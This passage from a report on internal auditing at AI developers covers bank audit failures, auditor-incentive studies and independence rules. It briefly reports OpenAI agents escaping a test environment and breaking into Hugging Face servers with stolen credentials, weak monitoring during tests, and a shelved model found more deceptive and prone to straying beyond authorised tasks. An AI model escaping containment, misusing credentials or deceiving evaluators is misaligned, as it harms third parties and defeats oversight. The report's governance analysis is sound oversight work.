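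The New York Stock Exchange gives newly listed companies a year to meet its internal audit requirement, and in August 2026 it proposed giving them five. It argued that these companies have too much else to do, and that other rules protect investors in the meantime, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). Internal auditors have an obvious interest in keeping the requirement, but the exchange's argument would be weak at an AI developer because Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover whether a model is safe to release.

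The NYSE also pointed out that Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq once proposed such a rule but withdrew it after receiving comments, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements*. Alphabet and Meta both trade on Nasdaq, so no listing rule requires their audit departments.

### Wells Fargo's auditors and the sales scandal

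Wells Fargo's audit department failed to test the controls involved in one of the largest scandals in American banking, even though it had much of what the Basel Committee recommends. Its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly attended board meetings. Its charter required it to check whether controls were adequate and working, and it had about 1,100 staff.

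Under pressure to meet sales targets, thousands of the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) what the auditors knew. Julian read newspaper reports about the problem in 2013 and raised it with a management risk committee. From 2014, the committee's reports consistently listed sales practices among the bank's biggest risks.

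Yet from 2014 to 2016, the auditors examined telephone and online sales but never tested the controls on opening accounts in branches, where much of the misconduct took place. An audit planned for 2015 would have covered sales practices in the branches, but the audit team removed them from its scope that October. Julian told the board's audit committee in November, and again in February 2016, that the audit would focus on sales practices. He testified that he did not learn of the change until March.

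Julian argued in his defence that auditors can reasonably monitor a business instead of testing it while its controls are changing. At Wells Fargo, monitoring meant following reports about the business's risks. The OCC accepted that monitoring can be appropriate, but not that auditors could rely on it for years in place of testing a high-risk area. It reasoned that auditors might otherwise never test a harmful process because it never stopped changing. An auditor at the developer in the example could use Julian's argument to put off testing the risk review after the revision of 12 April, and again after every later revision.

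Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the branch business, told his team that he wanted the managers they audited to see them as "more of a partner" than an auditor. He let the business's risk officer edit a draft audit report, and he promised its executives that reports to board committees would contain no surprises. The OCC found that he had failed to stay independent, although his position was separate from the branch business in the organisation chart.

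In January 2025, the OCC imposed penalties of $7 million on Julian and $1.5 million on McLinko. Both appealed to a federal court. In April, Julian settled for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, and both accepted personal orders to cease and desist from unsafe practices (OCC, 2025). The settlements ended the appeals before any federal court ruled on the findings.

Julian still rejects them, and in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he accuses the OCC of targeting him to distract attention from its own poor supervision. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had not acted effectively or in time. In 2015, one of its examiners wrote that the problem was management, and that the agency was giving managers "a 'free ride'" by concentrating on the auditors.

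These are good reasons to be careful about how much blame the two auditors deserve, especially since the OCC both brought and decided the case. The gap in their work is less doubtful. When the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say audit had tested for such activity in the branch business, but "I don't think we did". A board could catch this kind of gap by asking which of the company's biggest risks the auditors have tested, and by comparing each finished audit with the plan the board approved.

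### Does internal audit work?

Ege (2015) tested whether companies with better internal auditors have less misconduct by senior managers. The research began as a dissertation, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013), which used 1,398 yearly observations of 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. Ege used an IIA survey to score each audit team on its experience, certification, training, size and reporting relationship with the audit committee, and on whether the company used internal audit to train future managers.

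Misconduct meant intentional illegal acts such as fraud and bribery. Ege counted a case when American authorities took enforcement action or when the company settled a class-action lawsuit by its investors. An otherwise average company had about a 1.6 percent chance of misconduct in a given year. If its audit score was one standard deviation higher (a moderately large difference between companies), the chance was about half a percentage point lower, or nearly 30 percent. The relationship held after Ege accounted for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

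The study cannot show that better auditors caused the difference, since well-run companies may be more likely to pay for them. Ege tried to address this by looking at what companies did after their misconduct came to light. Their audit teams had been less competent than those at similar companies during the years of misconduct, and afterwards the companies appear to have hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors. This suggests that their boards thought competence mattered, but companies also have reason to make visible improvements after their misconduct is exposed.

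Ege could only count misconduct that someone discovered. The IIA supplied the data and has an interest in the result, though anyone else would have struggled to provide so much information about private audit departments.

When Ege separated competence from objectivity, only competence had a clear relationship with misconduct. Independence may still matter for a developer, because formal reporting lines are easy to record in a survey but may be a poor guide to who really influences an auditor. Ege quotes an audit committee member at a Nasdaq company whose head of internal audit reported to the committee's chair only "technically", and in practice to the chief executive.

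Later work on company accounts gives independence more weight. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott and colleagues, 2016) found that auditors' competence and independence matter in combination. Auditors may miss a problem if they lack expertise, or fail to report it if management controls them. *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, a British study, again emphasizes competence, concluding that companies should improve their auditors' skills if they want to stop managers from manipulating reported profits.

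Not every result favours internal audit. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study by researchers in Malaysia, initially found more abnormal accruals at companies with better internal audit, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Abnormal accruals are accounting adjustments that a company's business does not explain, and they can be a sign of manipulated profits. Companies with troubled accounts may hire better auditors to sort them out, so cause and effect are again hard to separate.

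The evidence for hiring competent auditors is moderate, and the evidence for any particular reporting line is weaker. All of these studies are about financial reporting or misconduct by managers, so they cannot show how many dangerous releases an AI developer's auditors would prevent, or whether those auditors could recognise a flawed test of a model's capabilities.

### What an AI developer could copy

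A developer's board could choose to adopt most of the bank model. It could let its audit committee hire and dismiss the chief audit executive, approve the budget and set the auditor's pay. It could write a charter that gives auditors access to all records and minutes and requires them to report unfixed findings and unresolved disputes about risk. It could also bar auditors from reviewing their own recent work, as the Basel Committee recommends. The developer could take these steps, and hire people who understand AI models, without a new law.

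The developer also decides whether to publish its audit reports. It could publish them without the details that would help an attacker, as the inspectors general do. If it worried about exposing weaknesses, it could wait until the auditor had confirmed the fixes, as the European Commission does. A developer's auditors have no subpoena power, so they would need contracts that let them see other organizations' documents. A contract with a cloud provider, for example, could give them access to the provider's logs of when an agent started.

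The main weakness of these voluntary arrangements is that the board could later withdraw them. A large developer could make that harder by writing its commitments into its published safety framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable. The developer could still revise the framework but would have to do so publicly.

Other features depend on a government. A developer cannot give its auditor the right to challenge interference before the EU's top court, or give a legislature the duty to confirm an appointment. It could invite a regulator to meet its auditors, but it could also stop doing so after a bad report. A bank cannot shut out its supervisor, which can ask why an auditor left, order the board to strengthen a weak audit function, and pursue individual auditors for failing to do their jobs, as happened to Julian and McLinko.

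AI developers do not yet have a supervisor of this kind, and New York's new office for AI would need similar legal powers to become one.

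## How incentives at AI developers bear on internal reviewers

Internal reviewers at an AI developer have no outside supervisor to back them, as reviewers at banks do, so they depend heavily on what their own company rewards and punishes. Ordinary job pressures can make reviewers lenient, so managers rarely need to order them to be.

### How pressure reaches a reviewer

In the invented example, an internal auditor compares the approval forms with the system logs in mid-May and finds that two teams started their agents before anyone had approved them. The auditor wants two more weeks to find out why. The public release is due on 31 May, and a rival has just announced a similar model for early June.

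Competition affects the schedule first. The head of research does not want to launch after a rival, so the release date stays fixed and the internal reviewer has less time for checking. The reviewer must then either report with a question unanswered or ask for a delay.

A sales team can estimate the revenue lost to a two-week delay and name the customers who might sign with a rival, but nobody can quantify the harm from an accident that the delay might prevent. The internal auditor also has a personal incentive not to ask for more time. If the company waits and the extra review finds nothing, everyone will know who asked for the delay, whereas if it launches on time after a weak review, probably nothing will visibly go wrong for a while.

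Being paid in company shares gives an auditor a personal stake in the launch. An auditor who holds 10,000 shares worth $80 each loses $80,000 if bad news lowers the share price by a tenth. A serious accident would lower the price too, so shares can also make people careful. But an accident might not happen, or might happen after the auditor has sold.

The auditor also depends on the managers under review. The auditor needs the research team's engineers to help read the logs, and the head of research decides how much time they can spare. Executives may influence the audit team's budget and hiring. An auditor who hopes to move to a better-paid job in research will want the people there to think well of them.

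Loyalty to the company's mission is harder to recognise as pressure. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in a letter to its safety oversight bodies that the company's mission "has been central to our lives" (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Such commitment can make people speak up, as these three did. It can also persuade a reviewer that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead, and that any delay therefore helps a less careful competitor. That argument may be right in some cases, but it applies equally to every delay, however good the reason for it.

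The auditor may, without being asked, describe the two early starts in the report as a timing issue and recommend a reminder to staff, and the release then goes ahead. Schuett warns of this kind of capture, in which auditors end up serving the managers they are supposed to check. According to the OCC, something like this happened to the auditor at Wells Fargo who let a risk officer edit a draft report.

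### Pressure on the people who run the process

The process owner is the manager responsible for making a process work. In the example, this is the head of the safety team that runs the risk review. Researchers in a hurry will press this person to approve forms faster, drop awkward questions or let an agent start while some answers are missing. This weakens the review, but an auditor can find evidence by comparing approval times, counting rejected forms and asking why a question was removed.

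Pressure on the auditor weakens the auditor's report. This weakness is hard for the board to detect because the board normally relies on that report to find problems.

OpenAI provides a clear recent example of pressure on the people who run a process. In July 2026, the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives about the company's security months earlier. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so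 that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

An internal auditor who read those emails could have told the board, before the break-in, that staff considered the monitoring inadequate and that the schedule had taken priority. It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI later replayed the events with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a live incident if the designers already know what went wrong.

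### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a rare experiment that changed auditors' incentives and measured the effects. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute had been required to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the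 measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half the plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
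- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution.

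Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot). The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

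The new system cut that share to about 5 percent. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit when repeat measurements put only 14 percent there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not simply come from better firms joining the scheme.

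Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few plants with very high readings, and it shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers cap the most extreme values.

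The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because plants received all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements alone would do little if a plant could still look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

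### What carries over to salaried auditors

The audit firms in Gujarat competed for clients, so a reputation for leniency could bring in work. A salaried internal auditor has one employer and earns the same salary whatever a report concludes, so has less to gain from leniency. But the auditor may have more to lose from a critical report. An audit firm that loses one plant as a client has others, while an auditor who loses a job at an AI developer may also lose unvested shares and has few similar employers to go to.

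The principle behind the central fund, that the people under audit should not control the auditor's pay, also applies well inside a company. Random assignment makes less sense in a company with one small audit team. A second person can repeat some of an auditor's tests, such as checking whether approval came before each agent started. But no instrument can measure whether the auditor asks the right questions, so nobody could score that judgement the way the colleges scored pollution readings. Accuracy bonuses might encourage auditors to concentrate on whatever is easiest to score.

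Gujarat also had a regulator that used the information. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. At an AI developer, by contrast, an internal auditor's honest report goes to a board, whose members may want the launch as much as management does.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, but certification and limits on repeat work did not keep these auditors honest, so an AI developer should not expect professional credentials to be enough. Better incentives made a large difference in Gujarat, which partly answers research by Bazerman and colleagues, discussed in the same paper, suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. However, the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an internal auditor works alongside the people under review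 all year.

### How often people put pressure on internal auditors

Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for the IIA's research foundation. *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, reports that nearly 55 percent said someone had told them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and some 49 percent said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. Almost a third said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

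Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* lists several forms of pressure on internal auditors, including threats of dismissal, physical threats, and quieter methods such as cuts to audit staff and budgets. Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that weak audit committees were sometimes to blame. In other cases, company lawyers wanted to protect an executive, or someone wanted to keep a finding from people who might later need to deny knowing about it.

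A much larger IIA survey in 2015 found lower figures. Of more than 14,500 internal auditors in 166 countries, 23 percent said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Another 11 percent preferred not to answer. Rittenberg's report combined the two into a "pressure score" of 34 percent. This is probably too high, since people decline to answer for many reasons, but some of those who declined may well have been pressured.

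The two surveys differ partly because they asked different people. In the IIA survey, 26 percent of respondents were chief audit executives, who deal with senior managers most often, and 44 percent were ordinary audit staff. Barclay Simpson's *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a recruitment firm's summary of IIA research, reports that chief audit executives most often named the chief executive as the source of pressure, while junior auditors most often named their own department. A board that protects only the chief audit executive could therefore miss pressure from within the audit team, including from the chief audit executive.

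Newer evidence is thin. In Australia, *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) reports on a survey the IIA carried out at a conference. One in seven internal auditors said they had been sanctioned for an unfavourable report, with sanctions ranging from bullying by colleagues to denial of promotion or dismissal.

These figures are rough. The IIA distributed its 2015 survey through mailing lists and social media, and auditors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. "At least once" can cover a whole career. The headline figures count instructions, not how many auditors obeyed them. But even the lowest figure would be too high for a board to assume that its auditors will never face such an instruction. None of these surveys focused on AI developers.

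### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Some of their work was close to internal review, though none of them was an internal auditor. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

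OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

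The three researchers deny leaking to the press and believe they stayed within the company's norms. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and replies that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to the researchers' letter, the executive had granted this access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when Wang asked. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the letter says board members and senior executives knew about this work.

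Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and working on safety does not exempt someone from the rules. But Korbak and colleagues also say that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, a reviewer could have broken a rule without realizing it, and a manager who wanted to remove a difficult reviewer could have found a reason to do so.

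The dismissals may affect other reviewers whichever account is correct. Colleagues who do not know what the three were dismissed for cannot be sure how to avoid being dismissed themselves, so the safest course is to say less to outsiders. The researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though the researchers are in a dispute with the company and are not neutral witnesses. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to limit METR's access, although Sam Altman publicly promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

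Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The reason for an earlier dismissal is also unclear. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said Beiermeister was dismissed for discriminating against a male colleague, which Beiermeister denies.

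### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

In the same week that the dismissals became public, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters: *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

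This decision is evidence that internal testers can deliver an unwelcome result and that executives will sometimes act on it, even when that means giving up a release. But the testers were not auditors, and the case does not show whether an independent reviewer could have forced the same decision if executives had disagreed.

The timing also makes OpenAI's motives hard to judge. The company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so releasing a model that had failed its own tests would have been unusually risky. Constantin reports that, according to the House Democrats, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that earlier in September, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling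 at maximum speed for much longer". That may be sincere, but only a similar decision made without a scandal would show that failing the tests is enough to stop a launch. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and its stock market listing

Incentives can also change the rules that reviewers apply. Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

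Critics thought Anthropic had given up its most costly promise. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February change.

Anthropic's argument is serious, but it is also the one that a company under competitive pressure would find most convenient. The change does not show whether the argument's strength or its convenience carried more weight, or whether anyone responsible for internal review objected. Under the new policy, an auditor who found inadequate safeguards could still report them but would have to argue for a pause on its merits, rather than point to the old policy's commitment to pause.

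Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17 percent on the first day, fell below the $83 offer price within a week and was about 45 percent above the offer price by 4 December. Employees who own shares can now see daily how investors react to company news, including news of a delay.

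A listing also brings obligations that encourage honest reporting. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, and American rules require it to have an audit committee of independent directors. It is too early to know which effect is stronger at Anthropic. Nothing about the listing shows that it caused the policy change nine months earlier, or that any reviewer has softened a finding because of the share price.

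### Can honest assurance be worth paying for?

A chief executive has good commercial reasons to want internal auditors who report bad news honestly. A developer that learns early about a weak safety process can fix it before it leads to injuries and lawsuits. Business customers who let an AI agent into their systems want evidence that it will not cause damage. Insurers have to pay claims, so they have reason to offer better terms to companies with reliable controls. Investors could lose a great deal from one serious accident, and regulators can punish a company that breaks its own safety framework.

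Buyers cannot easily tell an honest report from a lenient one. In Gujarat, plants paid less for an audit than it cost to do the work, which suggests that they were buying a document that satisfied the regulator. Business customers may create similar demand if they ask only whether a developer has an internal audit function. Customers also care most about harm to themselves, so they may press much harder for proof that an agent cannot leak their files than for proof that a model cannot help someone attack a stranger.

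Investors have not always obtained honest assurance. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang (2011) on a credit-rating agency, a company that judges how likely borrowers are to repay. Its internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency gave investors the less accurate judgments even though its own staff had produced better ones.

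Fines are too small to change the largest developers' decisions. California's maximum is $1 million for a violation, and Anthropic raised about $80 billion in its listing. Lawsuits could cost far more, but they can also discourage people from writing problems down, because a frank audit report may become evidence against the company. The lawyers and the people seeking deniability in Rittenberg and Miller's research were responding to this kind of risk.

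Insurers may do better, since they lose money when they misjudge a company. They could demand access to audit reports as a condition of cover. But for new safety processes, they too lack past cases from which to estimate losses. They also limit how much they will pay, so other people would bear most of the losses from the largest accidents.

The commercial case is therefore strongest for frequent, visible failures that harm paying customers, and weakest for rare disasters that harm everyone else. It is also incomplete, because employees' incentives can differ from the company's. Honest assurance may be worth millions over ten years to the developer in the example, but the head of research's bonus may depend on launching by 31 May.

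## Setting up the review body and keeping it independent

A board can reduce these pressures by defining the auditors' powers in writing before they find anything, because once an auditor has questioned a release, any argument about the audit team's budget or access will also be about that release.

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which sets the profession's rules, gives some duties to the chief audit executive and others to the board and senior management. If directors or executives refuse one of their duties, the chief audit executive must explain, with examples, how the refusal could affect internal audit's work. If they still disagree, the chief audit executive should record the reasons and make them available to outside assessors. AI developers can choose whether to follow the standards, so the main effect of this rule is to create a record of the refusal.

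### The charter

The charter sets out what internal auditors may do. The chief audit executive drafts it and discusses it with senior management, and the board approves it. The IIA wants it to cover at least the purpose of internal audit, a commitment to the standards, the auditors' mandate (their authority, role and scope of work) and their place in the organisation.

An AI developer needs to define the charter's scope with particular care. If the charter mentions only "operational and compliance risks", a research manager could argue that a review of internal AI agents is a scientific matter outside the auditors' remit. Safer wording would name the safety framework, every process the framework relies on, and the use of models inside the company before release.

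The Basel Committee also wants a bank's charter to state the terms on which managers can ask auditors for advice and when auditors may hand work to outside experts. A developer with a new safety process will probably face both questions within months.

The IIA expects the chief audit executive to consider at least once a year whether the mandate is still appropriate. New laws, reorganisations and changes of strategy are reasons to reconsider it. A developer could add revisions of its safety framework to that list.

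### Reporting line, appointment and removal

A chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. The functional line, for the audit work, goes to the board. The administrative line, for matters such as expenses and staffing, often goes to an executive, and the IIA recommends the chief executive. In its guidance, the IIA warns about a chief audit executive who reports administratively to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury department, which that officer runs. An AI developer would create the same problem if its auditor reported to the head of research or the head of safety.

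That warning exempts chief executives, but the exemption suits AI developers badly because a developer's chief executive may personally decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, as Anthropic's did under its 2025 policy. When auditors examine such decisions, the board committee could also take over the administrative reporting line.

Some developers have one board committee for the accounts and another for safety. The IIA allows more than one body to act as the "board", but then each committee may assume that the other is watching the auditors. It would be simpler for one committee to hire and dismiss the chief audit executive, and for both to receive every report on a safety process. The committee that hires the chief audit executive should meet them without other executives present at least once a year, and the IIA considers quarterly meetings better. With roughly 110 days between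 major releases, quarterly meetings would happen about once per release.

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) rules, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and should choose a stand-in if the post is vacant. But the board only gives senior management its views on the auditor's pay and performance rating, so an executive who cannot dismiss the auditor could still withhold a bonus. A developer's committee should decide both pay and rating itself.

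### Budget and pay

The board approves the audit budget. The chief audit executive must tell the directors when money or staff run short and what effect the shortage will have. The IIA asks boards to discuss skills as well as headcount. A team of ten accountants might be large enough but still unable to judge a test of a model's hacking ability. A developer's audit budget should include money for outside specialists that the chief audit executive can spend without asking the safety team.

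The IIA warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, or on the revenue growth of the audited business. It also warns against paying for the number of findings, which would encourage auditors to pad their reports with trivial ones. Given the results in Gujarat, an AI developer should also rule out launch bonuses for its reviewers.

Shares are harder to deal with, because they may make up much of what a specialist could earn in the research department. Paying auditors entirely in cash would remove their stake in the share price, but it would require more cash and could put off good candidates. As a compromise, a developer could grant shares that auditors sell on dates fixed long in advance. They would still own part of the company, but would have less to gain from an upcoming launch going smoothly.

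### Access, disputes and checks on the auditors

The charter should give auditors a right to unrestricted access and set deadlines for providing it, such as two working days for system logs, because the IIA counts both slow responses and outright restrictions as interference.

Auditors with unrestricted access must still follow the company's security rules, and they don't each need to keep a copy of everything. An auditor could read approval logs on the developer's systems without copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each permission should be in writing, with a purpose and an end date, and the company should withdraw it when the auditor no longer needs it. Jasmine Wang's dispute with OpenAI over access to an executive's email shows how much trouble an informal arrangement can cause.

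If the chief audit executive and senior managers disagree about an audit's scope or findings, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts so it can decide whether to step in. Normally the two sides talk first, which helps ensure the board hears management's view accurately. In the invented example, the chief audit executive might call the two early starts a control failure while the head of research calls them a timing issue. The charter could give them three working days to agree, after which the committee would receive both accounts in writing before discussing the release. The auditor would have no veto, but the deadline would prevent the head of research from keeping the finding from the board by prolonging the argument.

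The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) requires an outside assessment of the internal audit function at least every five years, and the assessors send their full results directly to the board. A developer might release about sixteen major models in five years, so it should arrange the first assessment much sooner, perhaps after a year. At least one assessor must be a Certified Internal Auditor, and the developer would also want one who understands AI.

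### Auditors who helped with the design

Auditors learn a lot about a new process by advising on it while the safety team is still designing it. They hear why each question is on the form, which alternatives the team rejected and where the team is unsure. They can also point out a missing question before anyone relies on the form. But if they later audit the process, they face a self-review threat because they are judging work they helped shape. An auditor who stays out of the design avoids this threat, but may have only a few weeks to learn what an adviser would already know.

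Under the IIA's rules, auditors must not assess specific activities for which they were once responsible. If they had that responsibility within the previous 12 months, the IIA presumes that they are not objective. The 12-month rule covers responsibility for an activity but does not mention advice about it.

There is no set waiting period for auditors who have given advice. The chief audit executive must confirm that the nature of the advice does not impair objectivity, and must choose staff for the audit with that in mind. An auditor who made a few comments on a draft form in February could audit the review in May if the chief audit executive had good reason to think the comments did not matter much.

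The ban on auditors assessing their former responsibilities has no end date, so an auditor is not automatically cleared after twelve months. From then on, whether they can assess that work is a matter of judgement.

A stricter rule applies to chief audit executives who temporarily take on other duties, such as running a safety process. An independent third party must provide assurance on that work during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. The IIA's explanatory notes describe the third party as overseeing the assurance, which is less demanding than providing it. A developer should follow the requirement rather than the notes.

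Bank rules make a similar distinction. The Basel Committee says that auditors should not be involved in "designing, selecting, implementing or operating" specific controls, though managers may ask for their input. It also says that auditors who come from elsewhere in the bank should wait out a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period before auditing their old work. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-6.5 Internal Audit* (2018) sets that period at one year.

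The point at which advice becomes responsibility is not always obvious. An auditor can advise the safety team to find out which files an agent can open, but one who writes the final question, chooses the approvers or signs the completed forms has done part of the safety team's job, even if everyone called it advice.

### How the rules for US government auditors differ

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US federal government for Congress. Auditors of American government programmes follow its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. An amendment to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2002) stated the two basic principles, that auditors should not make management's decisions or audit their own work.

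Under the Yellow Book, auditors identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are and apply safeguards, rather than relying on a 12-month presumption. The GAO test is whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor is independent. Auditors should be independent both during the period they are examining and while they do the audit, so someone who helped run the risk review in March could not simply stop in April and then audit the March records.

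GAO recognises that if auditors design an accounting system that an agency expects to use for many years, outsiders may doubt the auditors' independence in later audits too. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer replaced the whole risk review on 12 April, an auditor's February advice might hardly matter by late May. But if the revision kept the auditor's questions, the threat to independence could last as long as those questions stayed in use, even beyond a year.

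Judging whether an auditor's influence on a process has faded suits a fast-changing process better than a fixed waiting period does, but it is easier to abuse. A manager who wants a friendly auditor can always argue that the influence has faded, while a fixed period leaves no room for that argument. A developer could use both methods, with a fixed 12-month wait for anyone who ran or designed a process and a written judgement for anyone who only advised on it.

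Government auditors lose their independence if they take on management's responsibilities or provide ongoing monitoring of an organisation's controls, whatever safeguards they apply. Management's responsibilities include designing or maintaining controls and deciding which audit recommendations to carry out. The internal teams in the White House accord could break both rules.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (the Yellow Book) is also stricter than the IIA about what auditors should do when their independence is impaired. They should normally decline the audit or stop it. If they discover the impairment after publishing, and it would have changed the report, they should tell the people who received the report and take it off their website. The IIA requires disclosure but leaves the chief audit executive to work out a solution with the board and managers. The government rule is safer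 for readers, but at a developer with one qualified auditor, declining the audit could mean that nobody does it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to have one auditor advise on the design and another audit it. The second auditor should stay out of design meetings and not comment on drafts. This takes two people who understand the subject, which may be all the developer has, and both must spend time learning the same process. Even then, the auditor may be reluctant to criticise a close colleague's work.

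Auditors can also agree on written limits with management before they give any advice. GAO wants the two sides to record the purpose of the work, what the auditors will do, who is responsible for what, and any restrictions. For the risk review, one page might be enough. But someone has to update it when a process changes every few weeks, and a busy safety team may still treat a respected specialist's suggestion as an instruction.

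Management should decide whether to adopt the auditors' suggestions. A named manager could accept or reject each one and write down why, and a few reasoned rejections would be good evidence that the manager, not the auditors, was making the decisions. GAO requires this manager to know enough to oversee the advice, but not to be able to do the work alone. If nobody in management can or will take on this role, the advice impairs the auditors' independence. Unfortunately, this makes advising weak safety teams, which need the most help, the riskiest for that independence. Deciding on each suggestion also takes up the manager's time in the busiest weeks before a launch.

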